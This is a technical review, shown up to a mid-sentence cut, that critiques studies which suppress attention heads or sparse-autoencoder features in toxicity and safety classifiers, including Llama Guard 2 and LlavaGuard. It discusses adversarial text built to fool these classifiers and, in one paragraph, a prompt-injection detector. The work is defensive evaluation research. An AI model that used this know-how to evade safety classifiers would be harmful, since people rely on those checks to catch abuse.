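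Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the Jigsaw classifiers concentrated and the ToxiGen classifiers distributed. They attribute the difference to Jigsaw being easier to predict from individual words, which lets a classifier process most of the evidence in one place, while ToxiGen's implicit hate requires more varied processing. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who wrote the texts and how they were labeled, and comparing only two datasets can't separate these causes.

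A classifier for another kind of harmful text behaves more like the ToxiGen classifiers. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a 12-layer relative of BERT that detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. They scored each head by how far it pushes the logits towards one label and how much it contributes to the model's activations. Zeroing the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks made the classifier miss 257 more attacks out of about 10,000 (2.6%) and correctly pass 50 more harmless prompts out of about 20,000. Bouger and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network carry the same evidence as these heads.

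Setting a head's output to zero is also a fairly harsh edit. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, Kadem and Zheng (2026) warn that some of the damage may come from the unusual activations this produces. Setting the output to its mean instead reduces that risk. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used zeros throughout, which affects how to interpret their Jigsaw results.

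### Suppression as a patch

The second half of the study tests whether switching off an attention head can protect a classifier against adversarial text, which contains small changes chosen to make the classifier get it wrong. The classifier misses some toxic comments and wrongly flags some harmless ones, such as a complaint about the US immigration system.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga started from 7,400 texts for each classifier and kept the altered versions that fooled it. On Jigsaw, this left 5,026 texts for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, it left 5,116 for BERT and 4,496 for RoBERTa. The classifiers' accuracy on these texts is at most 0.21% because the researchers kept only the failures, although they describe the result as near-complete failure. RoBERTa on Jigsaw was wrong on just under a third of the 7,400 texts after alteration.

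They then zeroed each head again to find heads whose removal lowered the loss on the altered texts. "Recovery" is the resulting rise in accuracy from its near-zero starting point.

| Classifier | Best head | Recovery, one head | Recovery, five heads | Accuracy on held-out texts, one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | L9H5 | 50.5 points | 84.9 points | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | L6H1 | 70.4 points | 76.7 points | 71.6% |
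| BERT, ToxiGen | L9H5 | 23.6 points | 34.1 points | 23.1% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | L6H1 | 23.5 points | 38.9 points | 24.0% |

For the held-out column, they chose the heads on one set of altered texts and tested them on another. The results differ by about a point or less, so the recovery isn't an accident of picking the best of 144 heads. However, both sets came from the same attack on the same classifier, so the check doesn't show whether the recovery extends to other attacks.

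The same head ranks first on both datasets, L9H5 for BERT and L6H1 for RoBERTa. Furniturewala and Zubiaga take this as a property of each architecture. It could equally be a property of the starting weights, because both BERT classifiers started from one pretrained model and both RoBERTa classifiers from another. Repeating the experiment with a separately pretrained BERT would show which explanation is right.

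On Jigsaw, the heads that the attack exploits are also the ones the classifier most needs for unaltered text. This result contradicts the paper's own conclusion that the two groups are disjoint and that one can therefore remove the exploited heads with little loss of performance. The conclusion fits ToxiGen better, where the two rankings have different heads at the top. On Jigsaw, a patch that removes the classifier's most useful head should substantially reduce its performance on unaltered text.

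### The cost on toxic text

The abstract reports a recovery of up to 70.4 points and a loss of no more than 0.6 points on unaltered text, but the first figure comes from zeroing one head and the second from zeroing two. The researchers also measured the loss on a Jigsaw test set that is 7.9% toxic, where a classifier that never flags anything would score about 92%.

Accuracy on such a set barely falls when a model detects fewer toxic comments. Llama Guard 2, tested on Jigsaw in the same study, detects only about 6.5% of the toxic comments because its list of harms does not cover ordinary rudeness, yet its accuracy is still 90.5%.

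Furniturewala and Zubiaga provide the data needed to examine the 0.6 figure. They zeroed the top two heads in each classifier and measured the drop in accuracy on unaltered test sets with five different proportions of toxic text. Negative numbers mean that accuracy improved.

| Share of toxic text | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.67 | −0.63 | 2.35 |
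| 30% | 5.15 | 10.87 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 9.62 | 19.53 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 14.28 | 27.93 | 1.45 | −0.22 |
| 90% | 18.63 | 36.88 | 1.82 | −1.03 |

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the cost rises from 1.67 points to 36.88 as the share of toxic text grows. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average of two rates. If a share $t$ of the texts is toxic, then

$$\Delta A(t) = t\,\Delta A_{\text{toxic}} + (1-t)\,\Delta A_{\text{harmless}}$$

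where $\Delta A_{\text{toxic}}$ is the change in accuracy on toxic texts and $\Delta A_{\text{harmless}}$ the change on harmless ones. This is a straight line in $t$, and the published figures lie almost exactly on one. Extending the line to $t = 1$ and $t = 0$ gives the two changes separately. The researchers ran the same five mixes on altered text, so the method works there too. The next table is an inference from their figures and does not appear in the paper. It shows the change in accuracy, in points, after zeroing two heads.

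| Classifier | Toxic, unaltered | Harmless, unaltered | Toxic, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −21 | +1 | 0 | +74 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | −41 | +3 | 0 | +97 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | −2 | +1 | +13 | +34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +1 | −3 | +40 | +26 |

On Jigsaw, the patch recovers almost no altered toxic comments. Nearly all the recovery comes from harmless comments that the classifier flagged because of the altered wording and stops flagging once the heads are silenced. The classifier also stops flagging many ordinary toxic comments. RoBERTa's accuracy of 79.88% on the balanced set and 93–95% on the natural one together imply that it originally caught about 63% of toxic comments. After losing 41 points, it would catch about 22%. The patch therefore helps people whose harmless comments were wrongly flagged, but it would also let more abuse through.

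The make-up of the altered texts supports this reading. The 7,400 Jigsaw texts contained only 583 toxic comments. Even if all 583 are among the 2,415 that fooled RoBERTa, the other 1,832, or 76%, are harmless. A program that never flags anything would be right on at least 76% of the 2,415, and RoBERTa with five heads zeroed is right on about 77%. For BERT, the same program would score at least 88%, which is better than the 85% that zeroing five heads achieves. This reading would also explain why RoBERTa's recovery levels off so early, rising by only 6.3 points between one head and five, since few harmless texts would be left to recover by then.

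Furniturewala and Zubiaga draw a related conclusion from the changing drawbacks, that the suppressed heads are selective detectors of toxic text. But L6H1 may instead add roughly the same amount to the toxic logit on every text. Zeroing it would then lower all the scores together, which would produce the pattern seen on Jigsaw. Toxic comments just above the threshold and flagged harmless comments would drop below it, while altered toxic comments already below it would stay there. Replacing the head's output with its average would distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps any constant contribution and removes only what varies from text to text.

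Another useful comparison would be to raise the original classifier's threshold until it flags as few comments as it does with the head suppressed, since an operator can do that without access to the model's internals. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold would also be useful. Borkan and colleagues use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. Lowering every logit gap by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. If the AUC fell after the suppression, the classifier would have lost information about which comments are toxic.

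*HateDay* (2024), based on a representative day of Twitter posts, finds that hate speech makes up a very small share of all content. The 7.9% test set is therefore arguably closer to real traffic than a balanced one, but overall accuracy becomes an even worse guide as toxic comments get rarer. By the equation above, at a toxic share of 1%, zeroing the two heads would raise RoBERTa's accuracy by about 2 points, while its detection of toxic comments would still fall by 41 points.

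The ToxiGen results are more convincing, although they look much weaker in the abstract, because flagging less cannot explain the recovery in either RoBERTa or BERT. Zeroing two heads in RoBERTa recovers an estimated 40% of altered toxic statements and 26% of altered harmless ones, and changes accuracy on unaltered text by at most 3 points in either class. The small loss on unaltered text is in the harmless class, so the patched classifier flags slightly more. BERT's recovery is more skewed towards harmless text, but it still includes an estimated 13% of the altered toxic statements.

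### Suppression compared with retraining

The main practical advantage of suppression is that it needs no training. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared it with adversarial training, which exposes the classifier to deliberately altered inputs while it learns, and data augmentation, which adds examples to the training set. They report that suppression matches or beats adversarial training on Jigsaw, and that data augmentation performs best on ToxiGen. They attribute the reversal to the difference between concentrated and distributed classifiers, since removing one head can help much only if the attack works mainly through that head.

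A simpler explanation for at least part of the reversal could be class balance. Most of the altered Jigsaw texts are harmless, so a method that makes the classifier flag less text gets a high score. About half of the ToxiGen texts are toxic, so flagging less would raise the score on the harmless half and lower it by about as much on the toxic half. Separate scores for toxic and harmless text would show whether suppression still beats adversarial training at catching abuse on Jigsaw.

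In the published training curves for ToxiGen, adversarially trained BERT classifies 34.96% of altered statements correctly and RoBERTa 38.67%, each at the best of ten passes through the training data. Zeroing five heads gives 33.42% and 39.72% on held-out statements. The two methods perform about equally on altered text, since the percentages for adversarial training fit test sets of only about 512 and 450 statements, too few for a difference of a point or so to be meaningful. Adversarial training has a slight edge on unaltered text, where it raises accuracy from 82.40% to 83.16% for BERT and from 85.98% to 86.90% for RoBERTa. On this evidence, an operator with the resources to retrain has little reason to prefer suppression, though suppression could serve until the retrained model is ready.

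### Uneven results across demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also broke the recovery down by the group each text mentions, using 20 groups for Jigsaw and 13 for ToxiGen. They zeroed two heads in each classifier. In BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy on altered comments rose by 67.1 points overall. The gain was 100 points for comments mentioning intellectual or learning disability, 90.0 for Hindus and 81.8 for Buddhists, but only 57.5 for white people, 50.0 for bisexual people and 49.7 for Black people. On ToxiGen, recovery was highest for Native Americans, at 40.6 points in BERT and 43.2 in RoBERTa, and lowest for Chinese people and the disability groups. The researchers conclude that the classifiers have structural fairness gaps and that some heads matter only for particular groups.

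Several of these numbers probably rest on very few texts. Nine successes out of ten would give a recovery of 90.0 points, and nine out of eleven would give 81.8. If the Hindu figure comes from ten comments, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 60% and 98%. The ToxiGen analysis started from 940 annotated statements, of which 717 fooled BERT when altered, an average of 55 per group. With 55 statements, a recovery of 40 points has a margin of error of about 13 points. The figures are even less reliable where the researchers picked the most effective head separately for each group, as they did to compare women (51.35%) with Muslims (29.83%), because the best of 144 heads on a few dozen texts will look good partly by chance.

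Recovery could also differ between groups because their base rates of toxic comments differ, even if zeroing the heads has the same effect on every group. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* reports that 13.66% of comments mentioning women are toxic, compared with 28.28% of those mentioning homosexual people. If zeroing BERT's two heads recovers 74% of altered harmless comments and no toxic ones in every group, then a group whose altered comments are 15% toxic would show a recovery of 63 points, and a group at 35% would show 48. Base rates can't explain recoveries of 90 or 100 points, but those figures are the most likely to come from tiny samples.

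Borkan and colleagues designed their bias measures for this problem after noticing that the balance of toxic and harmless comments varies widely between groups in real data. One measure, the subgroup AUC, scores how well a classifier separates toxic from harmless comments about the same group, regardless of how many there are of each. Computing it before and after suppression would show whether the patch makes the classifier worse at telling abuse of a group from ordinary discussion of it.

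### Llama Guard 2

The study's last classifier is Llama Guard 2, which has 1,024 heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed each head in turn and tested the model on 500 unaltered ToxiGen statements, half of them toxic. With all heads intact, the model classifies 69.2% of these correctly. Zeroing the most important head, L13H18, lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, or 20 statements. That drop is larger than any single head caused in the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for ToxiGen, but far smaller than the one L6H1 caused in RoBERTa on Jigsaw. Ranking heads by how much zeroing them raised the loss also did not reliably predict the effect on accuracy. Zeroing L12H20 produced the sixth-largest increase in loss, yet accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

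They repeated the sweep on 1,000 altered statements that the model had misclassified. Zeroing L1H29 alone raised accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6%. None of the ten heads whose removal helped most was among the ten most important for unaltered text. The researchers suggest that Llama Guard 2 uses entirely separate representations for recognising hate speech and for the cues that the altered text exploits.

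The evidence for a complete separation is weak, because two lists of ten heads drawn at random from 1,024 would have no head in common about nine times out of ten. The separation by depth is also only partial. The heads that matter for unaltered text are in layers 7 to 14. The researchers place the vulnerable heads in layers 0 and 1, but four of the ten are in layers 12 to 14. The result does differ from the one for Jigsaw, where the same head came first in both rankings.

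The recoveries also overlap heavily. Zeroing each of the five most vulnerable heads separately recovers between 20.4 and 37.3 points, a total of 145, but zeroing all five together recovers only 40.2. The edits must largely be correcting the same statements, as would happen if each one made the model more likely to give the same answer. Without separate results for toxic and harmless statements, there is no way to tell whether Llama Guard 2 is recognising the altered hateful statements again or has become more likely to answer "safe".

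In another of their experiments, only 14.6% of the ToxiGen statements altered to fool BERT, and 8.3% of those altered to fool RoBERTa, also fooled Llama Guard 2. Altering statements against Llama Guard 2 itself succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000. Altered text is evidently tailored to one model, so some of the recovery after suppression may occur simply because the patched model is no longer the one the text was made for. An attacker could alter new text against the patched version. Not every change to the model produces recovery, however, since zeroing L31H14, the tenth head on the list, recovered nothing.

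Furniturewala and Zubiaga do not report how much zeroing L1H29 reduces Llama Guard 2's performance on unaltered text. The abstract gives the 37.3-point recovery in the same sentence as a drop of at most 0.6 points, so a reader would naturally assume that this limit also applies to Llama Guard 2. The sweep over unaltered statements provides only a loose bound. L1H29 is not among the ten heads whose removal raised the loss most, so zeroing it raised the loss by no more than 0.080. Removing any one of the four listed heads with effects closest to that limit lowered accuracy by between 0 and 1.6 points.

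## Zeroing single features for implicit toxicity in LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (October 2026), Park, Lee and colleagues zeroed single SAE features, a finer scale than whole attention heads, and recorded how the scores of harmful and harmless inputs changed. They used LlavaGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with 9 billion. Both models take images together with text.

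### Harm that arises from image and text together

The study is about implicit toxicity, meaning harm that arises only when an image and a text, each harmless alone, appear together. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two everyday examples of harmless acts that become offensive in context: telling jokes at a moment of mourning, and bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding in cultures that associate them with death. The term is narrower here than in ToxiGen, where toxic text counts as implicit if it contains no slurs or profanity.

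Most of the inputs come from *MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prejudiced questions about pictures. *MDIT-Bench* distinguishes explicit toxicity, which uses openly insulting language, from two subtler kinds. Single-implicit toxicity avoids such language but can be detected from the image or the text alone. Dual-implicit toxicity can be detected only from both together, and this is the kind Park and colleagues call implicit. For example, the question "Is the person in the picture suitable to be a leader?" may express a prejudice if the picture shows an adult woman but not if it shows a baby.

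Park and colleagues regrouped about 255,000 items from this benchmark into benign, explicit and implicit classes. Jin and colleagues had collected toxic material, and Park and colleagues do not explain where their benign examples came from. This makes it hard to judge how closely the benign inputs resemble the implicit ones, and a classifier may separate them by some superficial difference.

The image may also matter less than the definition implies. Jin and colleagues had the model Qwen2-VL-7B choose the one acceptable answer out of five. It succeeded 67.2% of the time with the pictures and 59.1% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. They take the drop as confirmation that the images are needed, but the model can evidently often choose correctly from the wording of the questions and answers alone.

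### What the edits change

In normal use, LlavaGuard judges an image against a written safety policy. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained the model to return a rating of "Safe" or "Unsafe", a category such as hate or self-harm, and a short rationale. Park and colleagues did not measure how their edits changed the Safe/Unsafe rating.

They averaged the layer 24 activations over all tokens, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per input. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on these vectors, keeping the 128 largest activations for each input, and then trained a separate classifier on the SAE features. This classifier, called the readout below, returns a probability for each of the three classes. To test a feature, they set its activation to zero in the readout's input and recomputed the three probabilities.

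The calculation doesn't use LlavaGuard's later layers, so the results show which features the readout depends on, but not whether LlavaGuard's own rating depends on them too. The experiment differs from a test on a text-only toxicity classifier in its inputs, in its averaging over tokens and, most importantly, in measuring the output of a readout rather than that of the model itself.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, did measure models' own verdicts on this kind of harm. They asked three vision-language models whether an image and a request were safe together, and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". Projecting out one direction over five neighbouring layers erased most of the difference between safe and unsafe inputs, whereas projecting out the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" at the output layer did not. A single direction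 can therefore strongly affect a model's verdict. However, the direction that had this effect was the average difference between safe and unsafe inputs, and an SAE may have no single feature that matches it.

To choose features, Park and colleagues looked for those that respond to the combination of image and text. They ran each input whole, with the text removed and with the image removed, and gave every feature an interaction score:

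$$s_f = \text{average of } \left|\,a_f(o) - a_f(v) - a_f(t) + \mu_f\,\right| \text{ over implicit inputs}$$

Here $a_f(o)$, $a_f(v)$ and $a_f(t)$ are the activations of feature $f$ on the original input, the image alone and the text alone, and $\mu_f$ is the feature's average activation on benign inputs. If $\mu_f$ is zero, a feature that is off for the image alone but reaches 20 on both the text alone and the original input scores 0. A feature that is off for both the image alone and the text alone but reaches 20 on the original input scores 20.

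They also tested how much of the implicit signal remains without the image. A classifier trained directly on LlavaGuard's averaged activations gave the text alone an average implicit score of 0.870. The same kind of classifier on Qwen3.5 gave 0.824 for the text alone and 0.812 for the whole input, so the image made almost no difference. LlavaGuard's score depended on the combination of image and text only when they first subtracted the image-only and text-only activations, as in the formula above. The score was then 0.862 for the whole input and 0.017 for the text alone.

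The SAE uses the averaged activations without that subtraction, and Park and colleagues do not report a text-only test for the readout built on it. Much of the readout's implicit score may therefore come from the text. If so, the experiment is more relevant to text classifiers than the models' design suggests, but "implicit toxicity" is a poor name for what the edits remove.

### Three features in LlavaGuard

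The table gives the results for LlavaGuard. The first score is the average probability the readout assigns to "implicit" on implicit inputs, and the second is the average probability it assigns to "benign" on benign inputs.

| Features zeroed | Implicit score | Benign score | Benign inputs misread as implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two at random | 0.873 | 0.780 | 14.8% |
| #8180 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
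| #8180 and #11594 | 0.000 | 0.753 | 23.8% |
| #1519 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Feature #15926 has the highest interaction score, 42.5, but zeroing it had no measurable effect because the readout does not use it. An auditor who relied on the interaction score would therefore have started with a feature that cannot affect the result. Feature #15926 might still matter to LlavaGuard's own rating, which the experiment does not test. Feature #1519 ranks only 14th by interaction score overall and sixth among the features the readout uses, so the readout apparently does not use eight of the top 14.

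Zeroing #8180, the highest-scoring feature that the readout uses, removed the implicit signal completely but also made the readout misclassify every benign input. A test on harmful inputs alone would have shown perfect suppression. When #11594 was zeroed as well, the readout classified most benign inputs correctly again. The two features evidently push benign inputs in opposite directions, so the effects of removing them roughly cancel.

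Zeroing feature #1519 removed the implicit signal and left every benign input classified as benign. Park and colleagues call it a validated handle, meaning a feature whose suppression they have checked on both toxic and benign inputs. The direction of #1519 has a cosine similarity of 0.833 with the average benign activation vector, which might suggest that removing it would damage benign inputs. Zeroing #8180 did damage them, although its cosine similarity with the same vector is only 0.129.

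Removing #1519 raised the benign score from 0.780 to 1.000. Before the edit, the readout misclassified about 15% of benign inputs as implicit and assigned a smaller share of its probability to "explicit". Both errors disappeared after the edit. The feature must therefore be active on many benign inputs as well as on implicit ones.

These numbers are consistent with a selective edit, but also with a readout that now labels every input "benign", which would score 0 on implicit inputs and 1 on benign ones. Scores on explicitly toxic inputs would distinguish the two explanations, since a selective edit should leave them unchanged, but Park and colleagues report none. They also do not say whether the readout labeled the implicit inputs "benign" or "explicit" after the edit.

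The random features are a weak control. At most 512 of the SAE's 16,384 features appear to affect the readout, so a feature drawn at random has about a 97% chance of being irrelevant. Zeroing a feature that does affect the readout can do a lot of damage, as it did with #8180.

### The range of four to eight features

Park and colleagues then clamped more and more features to zero, working down the list of features the readout uses. All figures in the table are average probabilities in percent.

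| Features clamped to zero | LlavaGuard, benign score | LlavaGuard, implicit score | Qwen3.5, benign score | Qwen3.5, implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 89.9 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 91.9 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 97.1 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 86.8 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 5.6 | 70.5 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 91.2 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 62.1 |

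In LlavaGuard, clamping four or eight features removes the implicit score and preserves the benign one, while one feature is too few and 16 are too many. The range of settings where tests have shown that an edit suppresses its target without damaging benign inputs is called the validated operating range. Qwen3.5 has no such range. Clamping up to four features spares benign inputs but does not lower the implicit score, and clamping eight or more makes the model misclassify most benign inputs.

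The range in LlavaGuard does not depend on #1519, since it is sixth on the list and a clamp on four features leaves it untouched. Zeroing #1519 also does not protect benign inputs once other features are suppressed, because the model misclassifies all of them when 16 features, including #1519, are clamped. An auditor therefore cannot assume that suppressing one feature will have the same effect in different combinations.

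The rows outside the range of four to eight clamped features support the suspicion that the readout sometimes gives every input the same label. With 32 features clamped, it assigns both benign and implicit inputs to "implicit" with 100% probability. With 16, 64 or 128, it assigns every benign input to "explicit" and gives implicit inputs an implicit score of zero, as it would if it labeled them all "explicit". Within the range, it may be labeling every input "benign". As with #1519, the missing scores on explicit inputs would show whether it is.

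The published results are also inconsistent about how LlavaGuard classifies benign inputs when the top feature is removed. Clamping one feature to zero should be the same edit as zeroing #8180, and clamping two should be the same as zeroing #8180 and #11594. Both sets of results give the same benign scores, 0% with one feature removed and 75.3% with two. But the clamp results show 100% and 24.7% of benign inputs classified as explicit, while the single-feature results show 100% and 23.8% classified as implicit. The two sets of results roughly agree for Qwen3.5, so different ways of counting are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. One of the LlavaGuard tables may have a mislabelled column.

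Both versions show complete benign damage from removing #8180, but they differ in which class the benign posts shift to. If an operator removes explicit content automatically and sends implicit cases to human reviewers, the edit would cause harmless posts to be deleted if the clamp results are right, or send reviewers too many harmless posts if the other results are right.

### The rebound in Qwen3.5

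Zeroing #12827, the feature with the highest interaction score in Qwen3.5, changed the implicit score by 0.001 and left the benign score at 0.826. Zeroing the top two features raised the implicit score slightly. Park and colleagues also zeroed #33, fifth by interaction score, because its direction overlaps strongly with the average benign vector. The implicit score on implicit inputs again barely moved, but the benign score fell to 0.147, and the readout misclassified 87.4% of benign inputs as implicit. #33 seems to indicate that an input is harmless, so removing it causes false alarms without suppressing anything harmful.

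Larger edits did change the implicit score. In the deletion test, Park and colleagues zeroed a growing share of the ranked features on implicit inputs. In the insertion test, a form of boosting, they set the same features on benign inputs to their values on an implicit input. The table shows the implicit score in percent.

| Share of ranked features changed | LlavaGuard, deletion | LlavaGuard, insertion | Qwen3.5, deletion | Qwen3.5, insertion |
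|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3 | 9.4 | 88.7 | 9.4 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 47.5 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| 20% | 0.0 | 40.5 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 86.2 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 87.3 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 87.3 | 69.4 | 88.7 |

In LlavaGuard, deleting the top 5% of features eliminates the implicit score, while inserting the same 5% into benign inputs raises it by only 1.5 points. These features are therefore necessary but not sufficient for the readout to detect implicit toxicity. In Qwen3.5, inserting 5% has a much larger effect, raising the score from 9.4% to 47.5%.

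In Qwen3.5, deleting 5% of the features cuts the implicit score from 88.7% to 12.3%, but deleting more weakens the suppression. The score is 37.3% when 10% are deleted and 69.4% when 20% are deleted, and it stays there even when every feature on the list is gone. An auditor who tested only one setting could therefore report strong or weak suppression, depending on the percentage chosen.

The insertion results help explain this rebound. Inserting all the ranked features gives benign inputs exactly the same score as implicit ones, 88.7%, so the list must contain everything that affects the readout. Deleting the whole list therefore leaves the readout with a blank input, for which its default score is 69.4%. No later layer was involved, so none could have restored the score.

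The most natural explanation for the dip to 12.3%, far below the default, is that the top 5% of features contain most of the evidence for "implicit" and the next 15% contain evidence against it. If the readout simply added up contributions to the log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), the published averages would fit a default of 0.8, a contribution of +4.0 from the top 5% and −2.8 from the rest. Together these give 2.1, or 88.7%. Without the top 5%, the total is −2.0, or 12.3%. Without any features, it is 0.8 again. The real readout may not be additive, and averages hide differences between inputs, but the arithmetic shows that a rebound can occur without a repair mechanism.

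The same reasoning weakens the LlavaGuard result at high deletion levels. If its readout defaults to something other than "implicit", deleting every feature will bring the implicit score to zero whatever the features mean. The small edits are therefore more informative. The middle rows of the insertion test are also more informative, because inserting every feature just turns the benign input into the implicit one.

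The deletion and clamp results for Qwen3.5 also conflict. The paper defines both edits as setting the highest-ranked features to zero. The list has at most 512 features, so deleting 5% of it removes at most 26. Yet no clamp between one and 128 features brought the implicit score below 62.1%, and clamping 16 and 32 features left it at 86.8% and 70.5%. Either the score drops sharply and recovers between the tested settings, or the two experiments differed in a way the paper does not describe. The deletion experiment's low of 12.3% needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

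### The effect on generated answers

Park and colleagues also tested whether suppression makes LlavaGuard's written answers safer. They used *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers five combinations of safe and unsafe images and texts. Two of these combinations pair a safe image with a safe text, and they differ in whether the pair leads to harm. Park and colleagues used 200 pairs of each of these two kinds. While LlavaGuard wrote its answers, they projected the directions of selected SAE features out of its activations at layer 24, at half or full strength. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged the answers. For the harmful pairs, the judges were told to count anything short of a clear refusal as unsafe.

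GPT-5.2 rated 95.5% of answers unsafe without the edit, 94.5% at half strength and 92.0% at full strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 91.0%, 86.5% and 83.5% unsafe. At full strength, the drops amount to 7 and 15 answers out of 200. The first could easily be chance, and the second is harder to dismiss as chance, but both judges rated the same answers, so their agreement that the rate fell is not independent confirmation. The study also has no control with random directions.

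The failure rate on the harmless pairs stayed at 0.0%, which is reassuring about broken or evasive answers, but a model that complies with over 90% of harmful requests is unlikely to refuse harmless ones anyway. LlavaGuard starts out about as unsafe here as an ordinary chat model. Lee and colleagues, using a different judge, measured an unsafe rate of 91.2% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same kind of pair. LlavaGuard was trained to rate images, which is a separate skill from refusing requests.

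Park and colleagues give several reasons why the effect is so much smaller than on the readout. The projection is a weaker edit than setting SAE features to zero. The model writes its answer token by token and may compensate for a change at one layer. The judge has only two options, so a change in an answer is recorded only if it is large enough to switch the verdict. The most basic reason is probably that the readout is a separate classifier, so its scores can go to zero without any change in what LlavaGuard writes.

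Internal scores and written answers can also diverge in an unedited model. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, gave Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller relative of the model in this study, 150 pairs of scenes with the same request. The model gave the unsafe scene the higher risk score in 92.0% of pairs when asked for a safety label. When it answered the request freely, it included a warning for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. The two tests used different prompts, but they suggest that even perfectly suppressing or boosting an internal risk score might change few answers.

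Barrios and Barrios cast further doubt on HoliSafe by testing 14 models on it with the images removed. The best model still ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 91.4% of the time, and seven models did better without the images than with them. These results cover the whole benchmark, and pairs whose image and text are each safe on their own may depend more on the image. Still, a lower unsafe rate on HoliSafe is not by itself evidence that an edit has changed how a model combines images with text.

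### The controllability profile

Park and colleagues use these experiments to argue that safety benchmarks should report four measurements alongside ordinary classification accuracy. They call the set a controllability profile.

Representation-level detectability is how well a separate classifier can recover the safety class from the model's activations. It can depend heavily on the test set. In LlavaGuard, a classifier on the averaged activations reached 91.3% accuracy on a random split but only 33.4% on groups of related items kept out of training, which is about chance for three equal classes. In Qwen3.5, accuracy was 87.7% on the random split and 88.2% on the held-out groups.

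Cross-modal specificity is how much the signal depends on image and text together. The runs without the image or the text are meant to show this. Qwen3.5 does well on detectability but badly on cross-modal specificity, so the two need separate scores. A text-only classifier has no image to remove, so its auditors would have to look for shortcuts within the text, such as relying on mentions of a minority group.

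Intervention sensitivity measures how much editing a feature changes the target score, and benign-preserving selectivity measures how little the same edit changes results for harmless inputs. Feature #8180 in LlavaGuard scores as high as possible on sensitivity and as low as possible on selectivity. Park and colleagues recommend reporting both as response curves because a single setting can miss a rebound. The LlavaGuard results suggest extending the selectivity test to the other harmful classes, since testing only harmless inputs cannot reveal that a classifier labels everything benign.

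They do not combine the four measurements into one score. They ask researchers to state the layer, the classifier, the features, the type of edit and the settings at which it worked. A profile describes a model only under those choices, so another SAE or layer might reveal a usable feature in Qwen3.5. The two models differ in too many ways to say why only LlavaGuard has one.

The profile also requires access to a model's activations, which outside auditors of commercial systems usually lack. With access, the computation required is moderate. Extracting the activations took about 15 hours on four graphics processors, and training the SAE took 28 minutes on one. Generating an answer took 3.09 seconds with the projection and 3.13 seconds without it, so the edit caused no measurable delay. An update to the model may require finding and testing the features and their working range again.

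## Unintended cues: negative emotion and gender

The experiments so far suppressed evidence that a classifier is supposed to use, but an auditor may care more about evidence the classifier should not use, or should not use on its own. For example, a classifier that treats every angry sentence as abuse will flag people who describe how others have mistreated them. A 2023 study of this problem covers text-only abuse classifiers, but it measures their response to a tiny boost in such evidence and does not test suppression. The SHIFT method does suppress unwanted features, but its main test is on a classifier that sorts biographies by occupation.

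### Is negative emotion enough for a verdict of abuse?

In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) call a property sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the property is present, and necessary if the label never applies without it. Negative emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse. An offensive joke can be abusive without any negative words, and "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains a negative word but isn't abusive. A classifier may still learn to treat negative emotion as sufficient because it is so common in abusive training examples.

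They compared three public classifiers, all based on RoBERTa and named here after their training data. Jigsaw was trained on both Jigsaw datasets. Civil was trained on Civil Comments alone, with an objective that also rewards equal treatment of identity groups. TweetEval was pretrained on 58 million tweets, then fine-tuned on about 12,000 tweets labelled for offensive language.

The first test uses sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers. Half of the 280 sentences are hateful descriptions of a protected group, such as "[group] are disgusting". The other half object to such descriptions, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". A classifier that reacts only to the emotional word will score both halves alike. If $A(t)$ is the accuracy at threshold $t$, the measure of falsely learned sufficiency is

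$$\text{False\_Suff} = 1 - \int_0^1 A(t)\,dt$$

Because the two halves are equal in size, this simplifies to an expression that the paper does not give:

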